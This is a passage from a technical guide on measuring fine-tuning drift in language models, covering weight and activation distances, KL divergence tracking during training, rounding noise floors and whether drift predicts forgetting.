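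Reports of sparsity therefore need to state the number format and the threshold for counting a weight as unchanged. Hoy and colleagues found that 88% of weights had moved by no more than 0.00001 under GRPO, compared with less than 4% under the evolution strategy. The two updates differed so much in average size that a fixed threshold would produce such a contrast even if both methods had spread their changes over all the weights.

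Many programs keep a float32 copy of the weights during training so that small steps can accumulate instead of being lost to rounding. Rounding can still occur when they save the model. Merging a small LoRA update into bfloat16 weights may erase part of it, which would leave the merged model closer to the starting checkpoint than the same model with the update kept separate. The distance should be measured on the version that people will use.

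Rounding can also create distance without any training. Converting a weight near 0.02 from float32 to bfloat16 introduces a typical error of 0.000035. Over 4 billion such weights, this adds up to an L2 distance of about 2.2, more than twice the distance that GRPO moved Qwen3-4B on its first task. Before comparing a fine-tuned float32 model with a bfloat16 starting checkpoint, it is worth converting the model to bfloat16 and measuring how far the conversion alone moves it.

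## Measuring how the internal activations have changed

A language model represents each token as a vector of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which reads the vector and adds to it. The vector after the last layer determines the next-token probabilities. A token's activation at a given layer is its vector at that point. This vector has 576 entries in SmolLM-135M, a very small model discussed below, and several thousand in larger models.

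Output measures show that a model's behaviour has changed, and activations can suggest where in the network the change arises and what it concerns. Weight distances are an incomplete guide to where it arises because, as Aguilar (2026) points out in *What Should We Freeze?*, a neuron with frozen weights still behaves differently when updates elsewhere in the network alter its input.

Comparing activations requires running both models on the same tokens, as for KL, and saving the vectors at each layer. Because the fine-tuned model began as a copy of the starting checkpoint, a given vector entry usually still has much the same role in both models. It therefore makes sense to subtract one vector from the other, which it would not for two models trained separately from scratch.

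### The size of the shift

Let $h_i$ be the starting checkpoint's activation for token $i$ at some layer, $h'_i$ the fine-tuned model's, and $\delta_i = h'_i - h_i$. With $n$ tokens, the mean shift and the usual spread of the activations are

$$\bar\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \delta_i, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|h_i - \bar h\|^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the starting checkpoint's average activation. The normalised mean shift is $\|\bar\delta\|/s$. It measures how far the whole cloud of activations has moved, compared with how widely it was scattered to begin with. The mean shift also has a direction, which one can compare with directions that researchers have linked to traits such as sycophancy.

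Shifts in opposite directions cancel in the mean, so it helps to also report the typical size of the individual shifts, $\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\|\delta_i\|^2}$. In their diagnostics, Ghosh and colleagues use this quantity divided by the typical size of the activations, $\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\|h_i\|^2}$, rather than by their spread. Activations at one layer often share a large common component, which increases their typical size but not their spread, so dividing by size gives a smaller value.

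Suppose two inputs have activations $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$, and fine-tuning swaps them. Each activation has moved by 2. Ghosh and colleagues' measure divides this by the activations' size, about 10, and gives 0.2, a modest change. Dividing by their spread, which is 1, gives 2. The mean shift is zero. Despite the swap, the cosine similarity between each old activation and its replacement is 0.98.

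A common component may help to explain a result in Chopra's *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). Activations before and after SFT had very high cosine similarity, but their features differed considerably when Chopra decomposed them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Some of that difference could come from the autoencoder, which had learned its dictionary from the starting checkpoint and may describe the fine-tuned model's activations less well.

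### Similarity of geometry

Another kind of measure ignores where the activations are and compares how they are arranged. If the starting checkpoint represents two questions about chemistry similarly and a poem very differently, does the fine-tuned model still do so? Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two models' activations for the same $n$ inputs, one row per input, with each column's mean subtracted. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA), whose linear form is

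$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

The matrix $XX^\top$ contains the inner product of the activations for every pair of inputs, and CKA is the cosine similarity between that matrix and $YY^\top$. CKA is 1 when the two sets of activations match apart from rotation, reflection or overall scale. Researchers usually report drift as 1 minus CKA.

Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one arrangement to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over. If $X$ and $Y$ are first scaled to a Frobenius norm of 1, then

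$$\min_R \|XR - Y\|_F^2 = 2 - 2\,\|X^\top Y\|_*$$

where $R$ ranges over rotations and reflections and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. That sum is the Procrustes similarity, and 1 minus it is the drift.

Neither measure would detect the swap in the earlier example, because the swap is a reflection. They would also miss a constant vector added to every activation, because subtracting the means removes it. These properties are useful for comparing separately trained networks, whose activation directions have no shared meaning. But they discard information when a model is compared with its own starting checkpoint, so the mean shift should be reported as well.

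CKA also gives most of its weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose one direction accounts for half the variance and ten others for 5% each. If fine-tuning erased all ten, CKA would fall only to 0.95, while the Procrustes similarity would fall to 0.71. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found the same weakness in real networks, where CKA failed to detect changes outside the ten highest-variance directions. Procrustes distance did consistently well on the paper's tests of whether a measure tracks functional differences.

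### Instruction tuning compared with rounding

In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju (2026) compared 23 pairs of models, most of them a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version, to gauge the typical size of drift. Raju ran each model on 200 short prompts, averaged the final-layer activations over each prompt's tokens, and measured drift with Procrustes similarity and a version of CKA corrected for small samples. Separately, Raju measured how far 16 models moved under quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, and under LoRA-style changes.

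| Comparison | CKA drift | Procrustes drift |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M, pretrained and instruction-tuned | 18.3% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, pretrained and instruction-tuned | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, pretrained and instruction-tuned | 5.0% | 22.3% |
| Pythia-1B, two pretrained versions | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| 8-bit quantisation, mean of 16 models | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| 4-bit quantisation, mean of 16 models | 4.2% | 9.7% |

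SmolLM-135M moved 13 times as far as the 8-bit quantisation average by CKA, but only 2.5 times as far by Procrustes. The 8-bit averages include other models, so they give only a rough comparison for SmolLM. By Procrustes, four of the instruction-tuned models, including Llama 3.2 1B, moved less than the 8-bit average, which is hard to believe given that instruction tuning teaches a model to hold a conversation.

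Some of the measured drift may come from differences in chat formatting. Raju applied each model's chat template where it had one, so an instruction-tuned model may have read extra markers that its pretrained partner did not. The 8-bit comparisons are unlikely to have this problem, since both copies come from the same model.

Procrustes drift is lower than CKA drift in all 11 pairs with up to 1.1 billion parameters and higher in all 12 larger pairs. Model size does not obviously explain such a sharp switch, and a difference in how Raju processed the larger models seems at least as likely. The Pythia pair has the lowest CKA drift of all, even though its second model was pretrained separately on data with duplicates removed rather than instruction-tuned. Two separately trained models can evidently have more similar geometry than one model before and after instruction tuning.

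Raju's LoRA tests probably did not use trained adapters. He varied the rank and the "initialization scale" but described no training. Ordinary LoRA additions start at exactly zero, yet at rank 8 the CKA drift rose from almost nothing to 32.4% as the scale increased, as one would expect if random low-rank matrices were added to the weights. From these tests, he found that Procrustes raises a false alarm in 44% of cases where accuracy fell by less than one point (a figure caption gives 38.7%), compared with 7.3% for CKA. SFT moves the weights in particular directions, so random perturbations may be a poor guide to its false-alarm rate.

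Raju recommends his own measure, Shesha, which ranks all pairs of inputs by the cosine distance between them and correlates the two models' rankings. It gave an average drift of 25.1%, against 12.9% for CKA. He attributes the difference to rotations that CKA ignores, but the drift version of Shesha ignores them too, because rotations don't change cosine distances. A more likely explanation is that ranking gives small differences between pairs more influence. The higher figure doesn't by itself show that Shesha is more accurate. When Raju added random noise to 26 sentence-embedding models, all three measures tracked the models' loss of accuracy almost equally well, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.94.

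### Which layers changed

In several comparisons, activations changed most in the later layers. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) computed CKA at every layer of four models and found the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a negligible mean shift in most of the shallow layers.

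Such profiles can be very repeatable. In a worked example with 150 prompts, *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) found the largest divergence at the third-to-last layer. It reports that the layer profile was almost the same with paraphrased prompts and across three fine-tuning runs with different random seeds, with correlations of 0.99 in both cases.

Finding the largest difference in the last layers repeatedly doesn't show that those layers are responsible for the new behaviour. Each layer receives the changes made by earlier layers, so the difference could grow with depth even if every layer contributed equally. For this reason, the worked example labels its result as correlational. Finding out which layers are responsible requires an intervention, such as the weight-restoring test described earlier.

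### Attention heads before and after training

A more targeted approach is to find the components a model relies on for one task and check whether it still relies on them after fine-tuning. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) did this for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They fine-tuned it on science questions, trained the resulting SFT model further with reinforcement learning, and compared both models with the starting checkpoint.

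The components were attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. To find the relevant ones, the researchers paired chemistry questions with altered versions, such as one with a different molecule. With $a_h$ the activation of head $h$ on the original question and $a_h^{\text{alt}}$ its activation on the altered one, they ran the model on the original with

$$\tilde a_h = (1 - m_h)\,a_h + m_h\,a_h^{\text{alt}}$$

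and adjusted the masks $m_h$, between 0 and 1, to make the target answer likely while switching as few heads as possible. The heads whose masks ended near 1 make up the circuit. If $C_0$ is the starting checkpoint's circuit and $C$ the trained model's, retention is $|C_0 \cap C| / |C_0|$.

The starting checkpoint's circuit had 297 of the model's 576 heads. The circuit had about 265 heads after SFT, including 52% of the original 297, and about 296 after reinforcement learning, including 68% of the original 297. The reinforcement-learning model retained more of its earlier abilities, even though its KL from the starting checkpoint was larger. Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that preserved circuits may explain retention better than KL does.

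The circuits are so large that much of the overlap would occur by chance. On average, a random set of 265 heads would include 46% of the original circuit, and a random set of 296 would include 51%, so SFT's 52% is barely above chance. Either SFT reorganised nearly everything or the method picks a somewhat different set of heads each time. Learning the masks twice on the starting checkpoint would help show which explanation is right. The circuits also come from chemistry questions, which are close to the training task, whereas the forgetting was on other tasks. The study covers only one model and has no circuits for the forgotten abilities, so it gives a reason to look at components but little evidence that losing them causes forgetting.

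### Reading the subject of the training

The mean shift can sometimes reveal what a model was trained on. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking, giving risky financial advice or loving cats. They ran each model and its starting checkpoint on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text unrelated to the training, and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens.

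They interpret the resulting vectors in two ways. First, they insert a vector into a simple prompt and record which tokens the model then predicts. For the cat-loving model, these included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Second, they add a scaled copy of the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it writes, which pushes its answers towards the training material. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model offered "a cozy cat coffee".

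Next, they gave these readings to GPT-5, which had to describe the training objective after sending at most five prompts to both models. It identified the broad objective for 91% of the fine-tuned models, compared with 39% when it had 50 prompts but no readings. The relative difference was greater for specific details, for which its descriptions received one of the top two grades for 30% of the models with the readings and 1% without. Another language model graded the descriptions, but changing the grader had little effect on the results.

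Minder and colleagues also tested whether the shift affected the outputs. They removed the fine-tuning's effect along the direction $\bar\delta$ and left the rest of each activation alone:

$$\tilde h' = h' - \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}\,(h' - h)$$

Removing the shift raised the loss on the training documents in all three models they tested. On ordinary text, it lowered the loss in two models and raised it slightly in the third, about as much as removing control directions did. The shift therefore helped the models predict the training documents but made two of them worse at predicting ordinary text. They interpret this as overfitting, since every training example concerned the same subject and a constant push towards that subject reduced the loss.

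They caution that narrow training data makes the traces artificially strong. When they mixed one part of general text into ten parts of training documents, the traces became much weaker. With equal parts of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the objective. In the Llama model, even the smallest share of general text reduced the traces to baseline, although the model also learned the false facts less well. Broad chat tuning left little or no trace. Readable traces are therefore good evidence of a narrow influence on the model, but their absence after a varied SFT run is weak evidence that nothing unwanted has happened.

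Activations may not be necessary for recovering information about the training. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) did this from the two models' output scores on unrelated text, by collecting the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely. A team that computes the full KL already has these scores.

### Movement without effect

Later layers respond to some directions in an activation and ignore others. If the next layer uses only the first entry of a vector, a shift of $(0, 5)$ has no effect on the output, but a ten times smaller shift of $(0.5, 0)$ does. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an extreme case in which researchers altered the activations in several layers to produce CKA scores chosen in advance, while barely changing the network's function. Conversely, *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation*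 (2022) found small activation changes that severely damaged the function of an image-labelling network.

One remedy is to weigh a shift by its effect on later layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) multiplies the mean difference $\bar\delta$ at layer $\ell$ by a matrix $J_\ell$, which approximates how the final activation responds to a small change at that layer. The product $J_\ell\bar\delta$ is small if the shift has little effect on the final activation. This is a linear estimate around the starting checkpoint, so, like the Fisher approximation for weights, it becomes less reliable as the shift grows.

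CKA values also have no natural unit. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) notes that they "do not carry any intuitive meaning", and Raju's results show how much the choice of measure can matter. Activation distance may still correlate usefully with forgetting across similar runs. But a drift of 18% can only be interpreted by comparing it with measurements from the same layer, texts and formula, ideally including one for a change known to be harmless, such as storing the same model in 8 bits.

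## Tracking drift through a training run

One measurement at the end of a run gives the total drift, but it can't show when the drift happened or what the model was gaining at the time. That takes a series of measurements during the run, and most of the work is keeping everything except the fine-tuned model's weights the same from one measurement to the next.

### The routine

Before training starts, the team chooses its prompt sets, generates the responses and saves both as token IDs rather than text, so that a later update to the tokeniser or chat template can't alter the comparison. The team then runs the starting checkpoint over these sequences and stores its log-probabilities. It measures the model's drift at step 0, before any update, and then at intervals.

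For a run of 1,000 steps, a reasonable schedule is to measure drift at steps 0, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000. The early measurements are closer together because some changes appear early and then partly reverse, as Elcock and colleagues saw with sycophancy.

At each of these steps, the log should contain the KL for each set of texts, the relative weight distance for each layer, the training loss and the scores on a few benchmarks. These measurements are most informative when they move differently. If the KL on new-task prompts levels off while the KL on prior-task prompts keeps rising, the model is probably still changing on other tasks after it has learned the new one. If the weight distance grows but every KL stays flat, the weights are moving in directions that hardly affect the model's predictions on these texts. A sudden jump in every measurement at one step suggests a bad batch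 or too high a learning rate. Keeping the checkpoints also lets the team measure drift later on texts that nobody thought of at the start.

### Storing the starting checkpoint's predictions

Full distributions take a lot of space. llama.cpp is a popular program for running language models, and *Perplexity*, the documentation for its measuring tool, lists the file of distributions for the WikiText-2 test set as 11 GiB for Llama 2 and 37 GiB for Llama 3, which has a larger vocabulary. For 400 responses of 500 tokens each and a vocabulary of 150,000, the log-probabilities take up 120 gigabytes at 32-bit precision.

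Storing only the 64 most probable tokens at each position, plus the total probability of the rest, reduces this to about 0.1 gigabytes. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared the two methods on compressed models and found that the full-vocabulary forward KL was typically only 0.3% larger. The shortcut is much less safe for reverse KL. Suppose the starting checkpoint gave 1% to all the unlisted tokens together, including one in a million to a particular token, and fine-tuning raises that token to 30%. Its true contribution to the reverse KL is $0.3 \ln(0.3/0.000001) = 3.8$ nats, but using only the 1% total gives about $0.3 \ln(0.3/0.01) = 1.0$.

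Running the starting checkpoint again for each measurement may be simpler than storing its predictions. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a pass over these 200,000 tokens takes well under a minute on a modern data-centre GPU, which may be no slower than reading 120 gigabytes from a disk. With LoRA, the program doesn't need a second copy of the model, because it can switch the adapter off. Processing a token without training on it takes about a third of the compute of training on it. Eight measurements of both models would therefore add about 11% to the compute of a run on 10 million tokens, compared with 5% if the starting checkpoint's predictions were stored.

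### How many prompts are enough

If the average KL per token varies between prompts with standard deviation $s$, the standard error of the mean over $n$ prompts is $s/\sqrt{n}$. As an illustration, take a standard deviation of 0.05 nats and 400 prompts:

$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{400}} = 0.0025$$

A measured mean of 0.020 nats then has a 95% interval of roughly 0.015 to 0.025. Halving the standard error would take 1,600 prompts.

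The standard error has to be calculated over prompts, not tokens, because tokens from one response tend to vary together. Several responses to one prompt should also count as one unit. In the same illustration, suppose the KL at single positions has a standard deviation of 0.5. Treating all 200,000 tokens as independent would give a standard error of 0.0011, less than half the real one. llama.cpp's tool calculates uncertainty from individual tokens, so its error bars are probably too narrow.

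A few prompts often contribute much of the total KL, so the usual formula for a confidence interval around the mean can be unreliable for small sets of prompts. A bootstrap is a good alternative. For a set of 400 prompts, the program draws 400 at random, with repeats allowed, and computes their mean KL. It does this about 2,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the means.

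No formula can detect a change that affects only prompts missing from the sample. If fine-tuning has badly altered the model's responses to a kind of request that makes up one in 200 of the prompts users send, a random sample of 400 prompts has a 13% chance of including no such requests, and a sample of 100 has a 61% chance. This is another reason to give safety prompts their own set.

### Successive checkpoints need the same prompts

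Suppose the KL is 0.020 at step 200 and 0.023 at step 500. If each measurement used a fresh set of 400 prompts, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{2} \times 0.0025 = 0.0035$, and the rise would be indistinguishable from chance. But prompts with a high KL at step 200 usually still have a high one at step 500. When both checkpoints read the same prompts, the standard deviation of the difference for each prompt is

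$$\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\rho s_1 s_2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of readings. With $\rho = 0.95$ and both standard deviations at 0.05, this is 0.016, so the standard error falls to 0.0008 and the same rise is nearly four times as large as its error.

The llama.cpp measurements include an example, though it uses perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. An 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 6.234 ± 0.038, but its perplexity differed from that of the 16-bit original on the same text by 0.0027 ± 0.0010.

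Neither error covers variation between training runs. To claim that one dataset causes more drift than another, a team also needs several runs on each with different random seeds.

### The noise floor

Two copies of the same weights can give different probabilities. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. In bfloat16, for example, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice gives 256, but adding the two ones first gives 258. A model's forward pass contains billions of additions, and their order varies with the software, hardware and batch size.

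A model on a server may answer the same prompt differently from one minute to the next. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the calculations in a forward pass are deterministic, but users still see varying results because the batch size changes with the server's load.

The noise floor is the drift reading that these differences produce without any training. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured one source in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*. During generation, a program caches its work on earlier tokens, whereas a full forward pass processes the whole text at once. For the same model, the KL between the two was about $10^{-10}$ nats in 32-bit precision, 0.00002 in FP16 (a 16-bit format with finer spacing than bfloat16) and 0.0011 in bfloat16. A team that saved the reference log-probabilities during generation and measured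 later checkpoints with full passes would therefore have a noise floor of about 0.001 nats in bfloat16.

Researchers in reinforcement learning have the same problem because they often generate text with one program and train with another. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) reports that the discrepancy between the two programs grew with the length of the response and was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in bfloat16. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025), the KL between the two programs stayed above zero throughout training, but was exactly zero when the researchers made the programs' arithmetic match bit for bit.

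Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, compared several sources of noise by counting how many answers changed on the same 2,400 questions. They used two models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, that choose from a fixed list of answers.

| What changed | Changed choices out of 2,400 |
|---|---|
| Restarting llama.cpp | 0 |
| Restarting vLLM, another inference program | 0 to 22 |
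| Moving to a different program | 6 to 16 |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 8 to 15 |
| A different implementation of one layer type | 10 to 14 |
| Storing the weights in 8 bits | 21 to 51 |
| Storing the weights in 4 bits | 84 to 139 |

Restarting vLLM with identical settings changed none of the 9-billion-parameter model's choices in bfloat16 but changed 20 in a 4-bit format, so a noise floor measured on one version of a model doesn't carry over to another. Blagojevich and Sunderland had predicted that one of the 8-bit formats would be no noisier than a restart, but it was noisier. These results are counts of changed choices, not KL values, but the same sources of noise affect drift measurements.

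To find the floor for an SFT run, a team can run the whole measurement twice on the starting checkpoint, changing whatever might also differ between later measurements, such as the batch size, the machine or the inference program. Even if none of these will change, it is useful to compare 16-bit with 32-bit arithmetic, because two identical passes make identical rounding errors. These cancel, so comparing the starting checkpoint with itself should give exactly zero. The errors will cancel less completely once the weights differ.

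The team should track drift by comparing log-probabilities on fixed text rather than comparing freshly generated responses, because rounding differences alone can change what a model generates. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, found that the same model produced different outputs in bfloat16 and FP16 on identical hardware, even when it always chose the most likely token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that a small rounding difference in an early token can make a long chain of reasoning diverge.

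### Quantised copies as a yardstick

Quantisation changes a model on purpose, so it isn't noise in the strict sense, but a quantised copy of the starting checkpoint is as useful a yardstick for KL as it is for activations. The llama.cpp documentation gives these figures for Llama 3 8B on WikiText-2:

| Compared with the 16-bit model | Mean KL per token (nats) | Positions with a new likeliest token |
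|---|---|---|
| The other 16-bit format | 0.000025 | 0.3% |
| 8-bit | 0.0014 | 2.3% |
| 4-bit | 0.031 | 8.1% |
| 2-bit | 0.445 | 28.9% |

The first row comes from a separate test that compared bfloat16 with FP16. Storing the reference scores can raise the floor by itself. In the main test, the tool saved them as 16-bit integers, and this rounding accounted for a KL of 0.00055. The scale also depends on the model. In Llama 2 7B, 8-bit quantisation gave a KL of only 0.0004.

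Comparing models by their changed answers goes back to *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024). They tested six quantisation schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy moved by 2% at most, while up to 13.6% of the answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The two kinds of change roughly cancelled because the models had been less sure of their wrong answers, so those changed about twice as often or more. Dutta and colleagues proposed reporting KL and these "flips" alongside accuracy. KL and flips had a rank correlation of 0.981 on MMLU.

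Despite that correlation, the same KL can correspond to different numbers of changed answers. Felicio compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with their originals. The share of positions where the most likely token changed was close to the total variation distance, with a median ratio of 1.05. This share grew roughly in proportion to the square root of KL, but the ratio between them varied fourfold across models and texts, partly because a few tokens can account for most of the average KL. Logging total variation alongside KL takes almost no extra work and makes measurements on different texts easier to compare.

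*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) added random noise to six models and found that they kept their accuracy as long as the KL stayed below 0.01. SFT doesn't change a model at random, so the same threshold may not apply.

### False readings

Most mistakes in measuring drift produce a plausible number and no error message. Measuring drift at step 0 catches several of them, because the result should be zero or at the noise floor.

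| Mistake | Sign that gives it away |
|---|---|
| The two models receive different chat templates | KL well above zero at step 0, often highest at the start of the response |
| Both models receive the same wrong template | Step 0 looks fine, but the starting checkpoint's own responses ramble or never stop |
| Dropout is still on | Two measurements of one checkpoint disagree |
| The program never loads the LoRA adapter, or leaves it on for the reference | KL stays at zero while the training loss falls |
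| The average includes padding | The reading changes with batch size by far more than the noise floor |
| The models use different tokenisers | Different token numbers for the same text, and an enormous KL or an error at step 0 |
| Response lengths have changed | The average moves, but the KL at each position doesn't |
| The KL calculation uses too little precision | Negative averages, or exact zeros for models that differ |

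Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training. In LoRA it often applies only to the adapter's input. The step-0 test then passes even with dropout on, because the adapter's output is zero at step 0 whatever its input. The noise appears only at later checkpoints, where measuring the same checkpoint twice will reveal it. Padding tokens are filler that brings the responses in a batch to equal length. A correct mask excludes them from the average, though rounding will still cause tiny changes with batch size.

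Response length can distort the average KL per token, mainly when the fine-tuned model generates new responses at each checkpoint. Suppose the KL is 0.1 nats at each of the first 50 tokens and 0.01 at every later one. The average is 0.055 for a 100-token response and 0.019 for a 500-token response. If the model learns to write 500 tokens instead of 100, the average falls by about two thirds even though the KL at each position is the same. Plotting the KL against token position shows that only the length has changed.

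When two distributions are nearly equal, rounding errors can be larger than the KL itself, because the KL is what remains after much larger positive and negative terms cancel. Yang and colleagues compared a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with two 8-bit copies in FP16. PyTorch's standard function gave a mean KL that was 19% too low for one copy and 4% too low for the other, with negative values at 30% and 12% of tokens. With its default averaging, it returned exactly zero for both. Replacing negative values with zero, as PyTorch users are often told to do, hides the symptom but leaves the other errors in place. Higher precision inside the function doesn't fully help either if the probabilities going into it are already rounded. The safe course is to convert the raw scores to 64-bit numbers before doing the rest of the calculation.

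### The curves for SFT and GRPO

In *GFT*, Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on NuminaMath, a large collection of problems with worked solutions. They compared SFT with GRPO and with their own method, Group Fine-Tuning, which learns from a mixture of expert, teacher and self-written responses. For each method, they plotted throughout training the average KL between the model and its starting checkpoint, measured on the training data.

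SFT had the highest KL and GRPO the lowest, even though GRPO had no KL penalty. Group Fine-Tuning's KL stayed close to GRPO's. All the methods reached their best accuracy at about step 100, so measuring every 500 steps would have given no readings between the start of training and that peak.

Drift should be interpreted alongside what the model learned. SFT drifted more than GRPO but had no general advantage on the task. It scored higher on three of six mathematics benchmarks and lower on the other three. The largest gap was on problems from AMC 2023, a school competition, where GRPO reached 44.8% and SFT 31.3%, from a starting score of 30.2%.

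It is less clear how much of the gap between the curves reflects a difference in the models as a whole. If the KL was computed on the worked solutions, as "training data" suggests, the SFT model was measured on the same tokens it was trained to reproduce, while the GRPO model was trained on its own responses. That would favour GRPO, and the gap might be smaller on responses from the starting checkpoint. The runs also differed in data, with SFT using 100,000 problems with one solution each and GRPO using 10,000 problems with eight responses each. The paper doesn't give the direction of the KL, the number of texts or any error bars.

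Gan and colleagues treat the KL as a proxy for forgetting, following Shenfeld and colleagues, but they measured forgetting on a different model, Llama 3.2 3B. SFT lost between 4 and 8 points on three general reasoning tests, while GRPO lost about 1.5 on two and gained 1.8 on the third. The KL curves rank the two methods the same way, which is encouraging, but the paper doesn't report both measurements for any single model.

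### What a drift report should state

A reader can't interpret or repeat a drift measurement without the following details:

- **Models:** the exact starting checkpoint and fine-tuned checkpoint, their number formats, and whether any LoRA adapter was merged.
- **Texts:** the source and number of prompts in each set, whether they were held out from training, who wrote the continuations and with what sampling settings, and the chat template.
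- **Measure:** the direction of the KL, full vocabulary or top tokens, the estimator if the program used sampled tokens, and whether the figure is per token or per response. A per-token figure also needs its averaging rule.
- **Software:** the inference program and version, the precision of the model and of the KL calculation, and the batch size.
- **Uncertainty:** the step-0 reading, the noise floor and how the team obtained it, the standard error over prompts, and the number of training runs.
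- **Results:** the mean and the highest percentiles for each set of texts at every measured step, with the training loss and benchmark scores from the same steps.

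## Whether drift predicts lost capabilities

Drift can warn of forgetting only if runs that drift further also tend to lose more of the model's earlier capabilities. The best evidence that they do comes from Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that forward KL on the new task's prompts predicted forgetting almost perfectly in a small image network and moderately well in language models. Later studies found weaker correlations, no correlation, or even negative ones, though some of these results come from very few runs.

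### Equal gains with unequal losses

Shenfeld and colleagues compared SFT with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can in simulation. For each task, they trained some models with SFT and others with reinforcement learning (GRPO for the language models). The reinforcement learning runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

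Six benchmarks measured the language models' forgetting: HellaSwag and Winogrande (common sense), TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions), MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval (instruction following) and HumanEval (programming). The robot's forgetting was measured on an old skill, opening and closing drawers.

A high learning rate may make a model both learn more and forget more, so comparing one SFT run with one reinforcement-learning run would prove little. The comparison therefore used dozens of models trained with different settings. For each method, it looked at the runs that no other run of that method beat on the new task without doing worse on the old ones. Models trained with reinforcement learning improved on the new task and kept nearly all of their old performance, while models trained with SFT lost more as they learned more. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with sharp losses.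 The listed settings allow 80 combinations for SFT and only 10 for reinforcement learning, so the gap is more convincing because SFT had more chances to find a good compromise. SFT on the chemistry questions showed the same trade-off in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

Harmon and colleagues report milder forgetting. They compared released models with their starting checkpoints on 12 benchmarks covering nearly 100 subdomains. After correcting for guessing, they call forgetting low if fewer than 10% of questions go from right to wrong, moderate if 10% to 20% do, and high if more than 20% do. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, which was greatest on questions about culture and general knowledge and smaller in larger models. Training pretrained models on worked reasoning brought large gains in mathematics and logic. It caused little forgetting in most categories, but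 moderate forgetting in knowledge and high forgetting in culture.

For reasoning training, Harmon and colleagues grouped SFT with reinforcement learning because models seemed to forget similar amounts under both. Released models differ in their data, size and length of training, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that developers can often avoid the heavy losses that SFT caused in the experiments above. When the starting checkpoint was already instruction-tuned, as in many SFT projects, small datasets caused little forgetting and large ones had mixed effects that no single factor explained. Harmon and colleagues did not relate these losses to KL, so their results show the size of the losses but not whether drift predicts them.

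### Which measure predicts best

Comparing possible predictors takes hundreds of training runs, which would require a lot of compute with reinforcement learning on language models, so Shenfeld and colleagues used a toy task. The task, ParityMNIST, uses the MNIST collection of handwritten digit images. A network labels each image with one of the ten digits but only has to get odd or even right, so any even label is correct for an image of a 4. The network can therefore solve the task perfectly in many ways, much as a language model can word a correct answer in many ways.

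They first trained a three-layer network on 500 of these images and 500 images of clothing from FashionMNIST. Then they fine-tuned it on ParityMNIST alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another labelled each even digit 0 or 4 at random, and each odd digit 1 or 5. Other runs used GRPO, with and without a KL penalty. Across 15 learning rates, two schedules and two training lengths, and counting intermediate checkpoints, they had about 500 models for each method.

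For each measure of drift, they fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting. The table gives each curve's $R^2$, the share of the variation in forgetting that it accounts for.

| Measure of change in the toy network | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
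| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Change in output distribution, L2 | 0.56 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |

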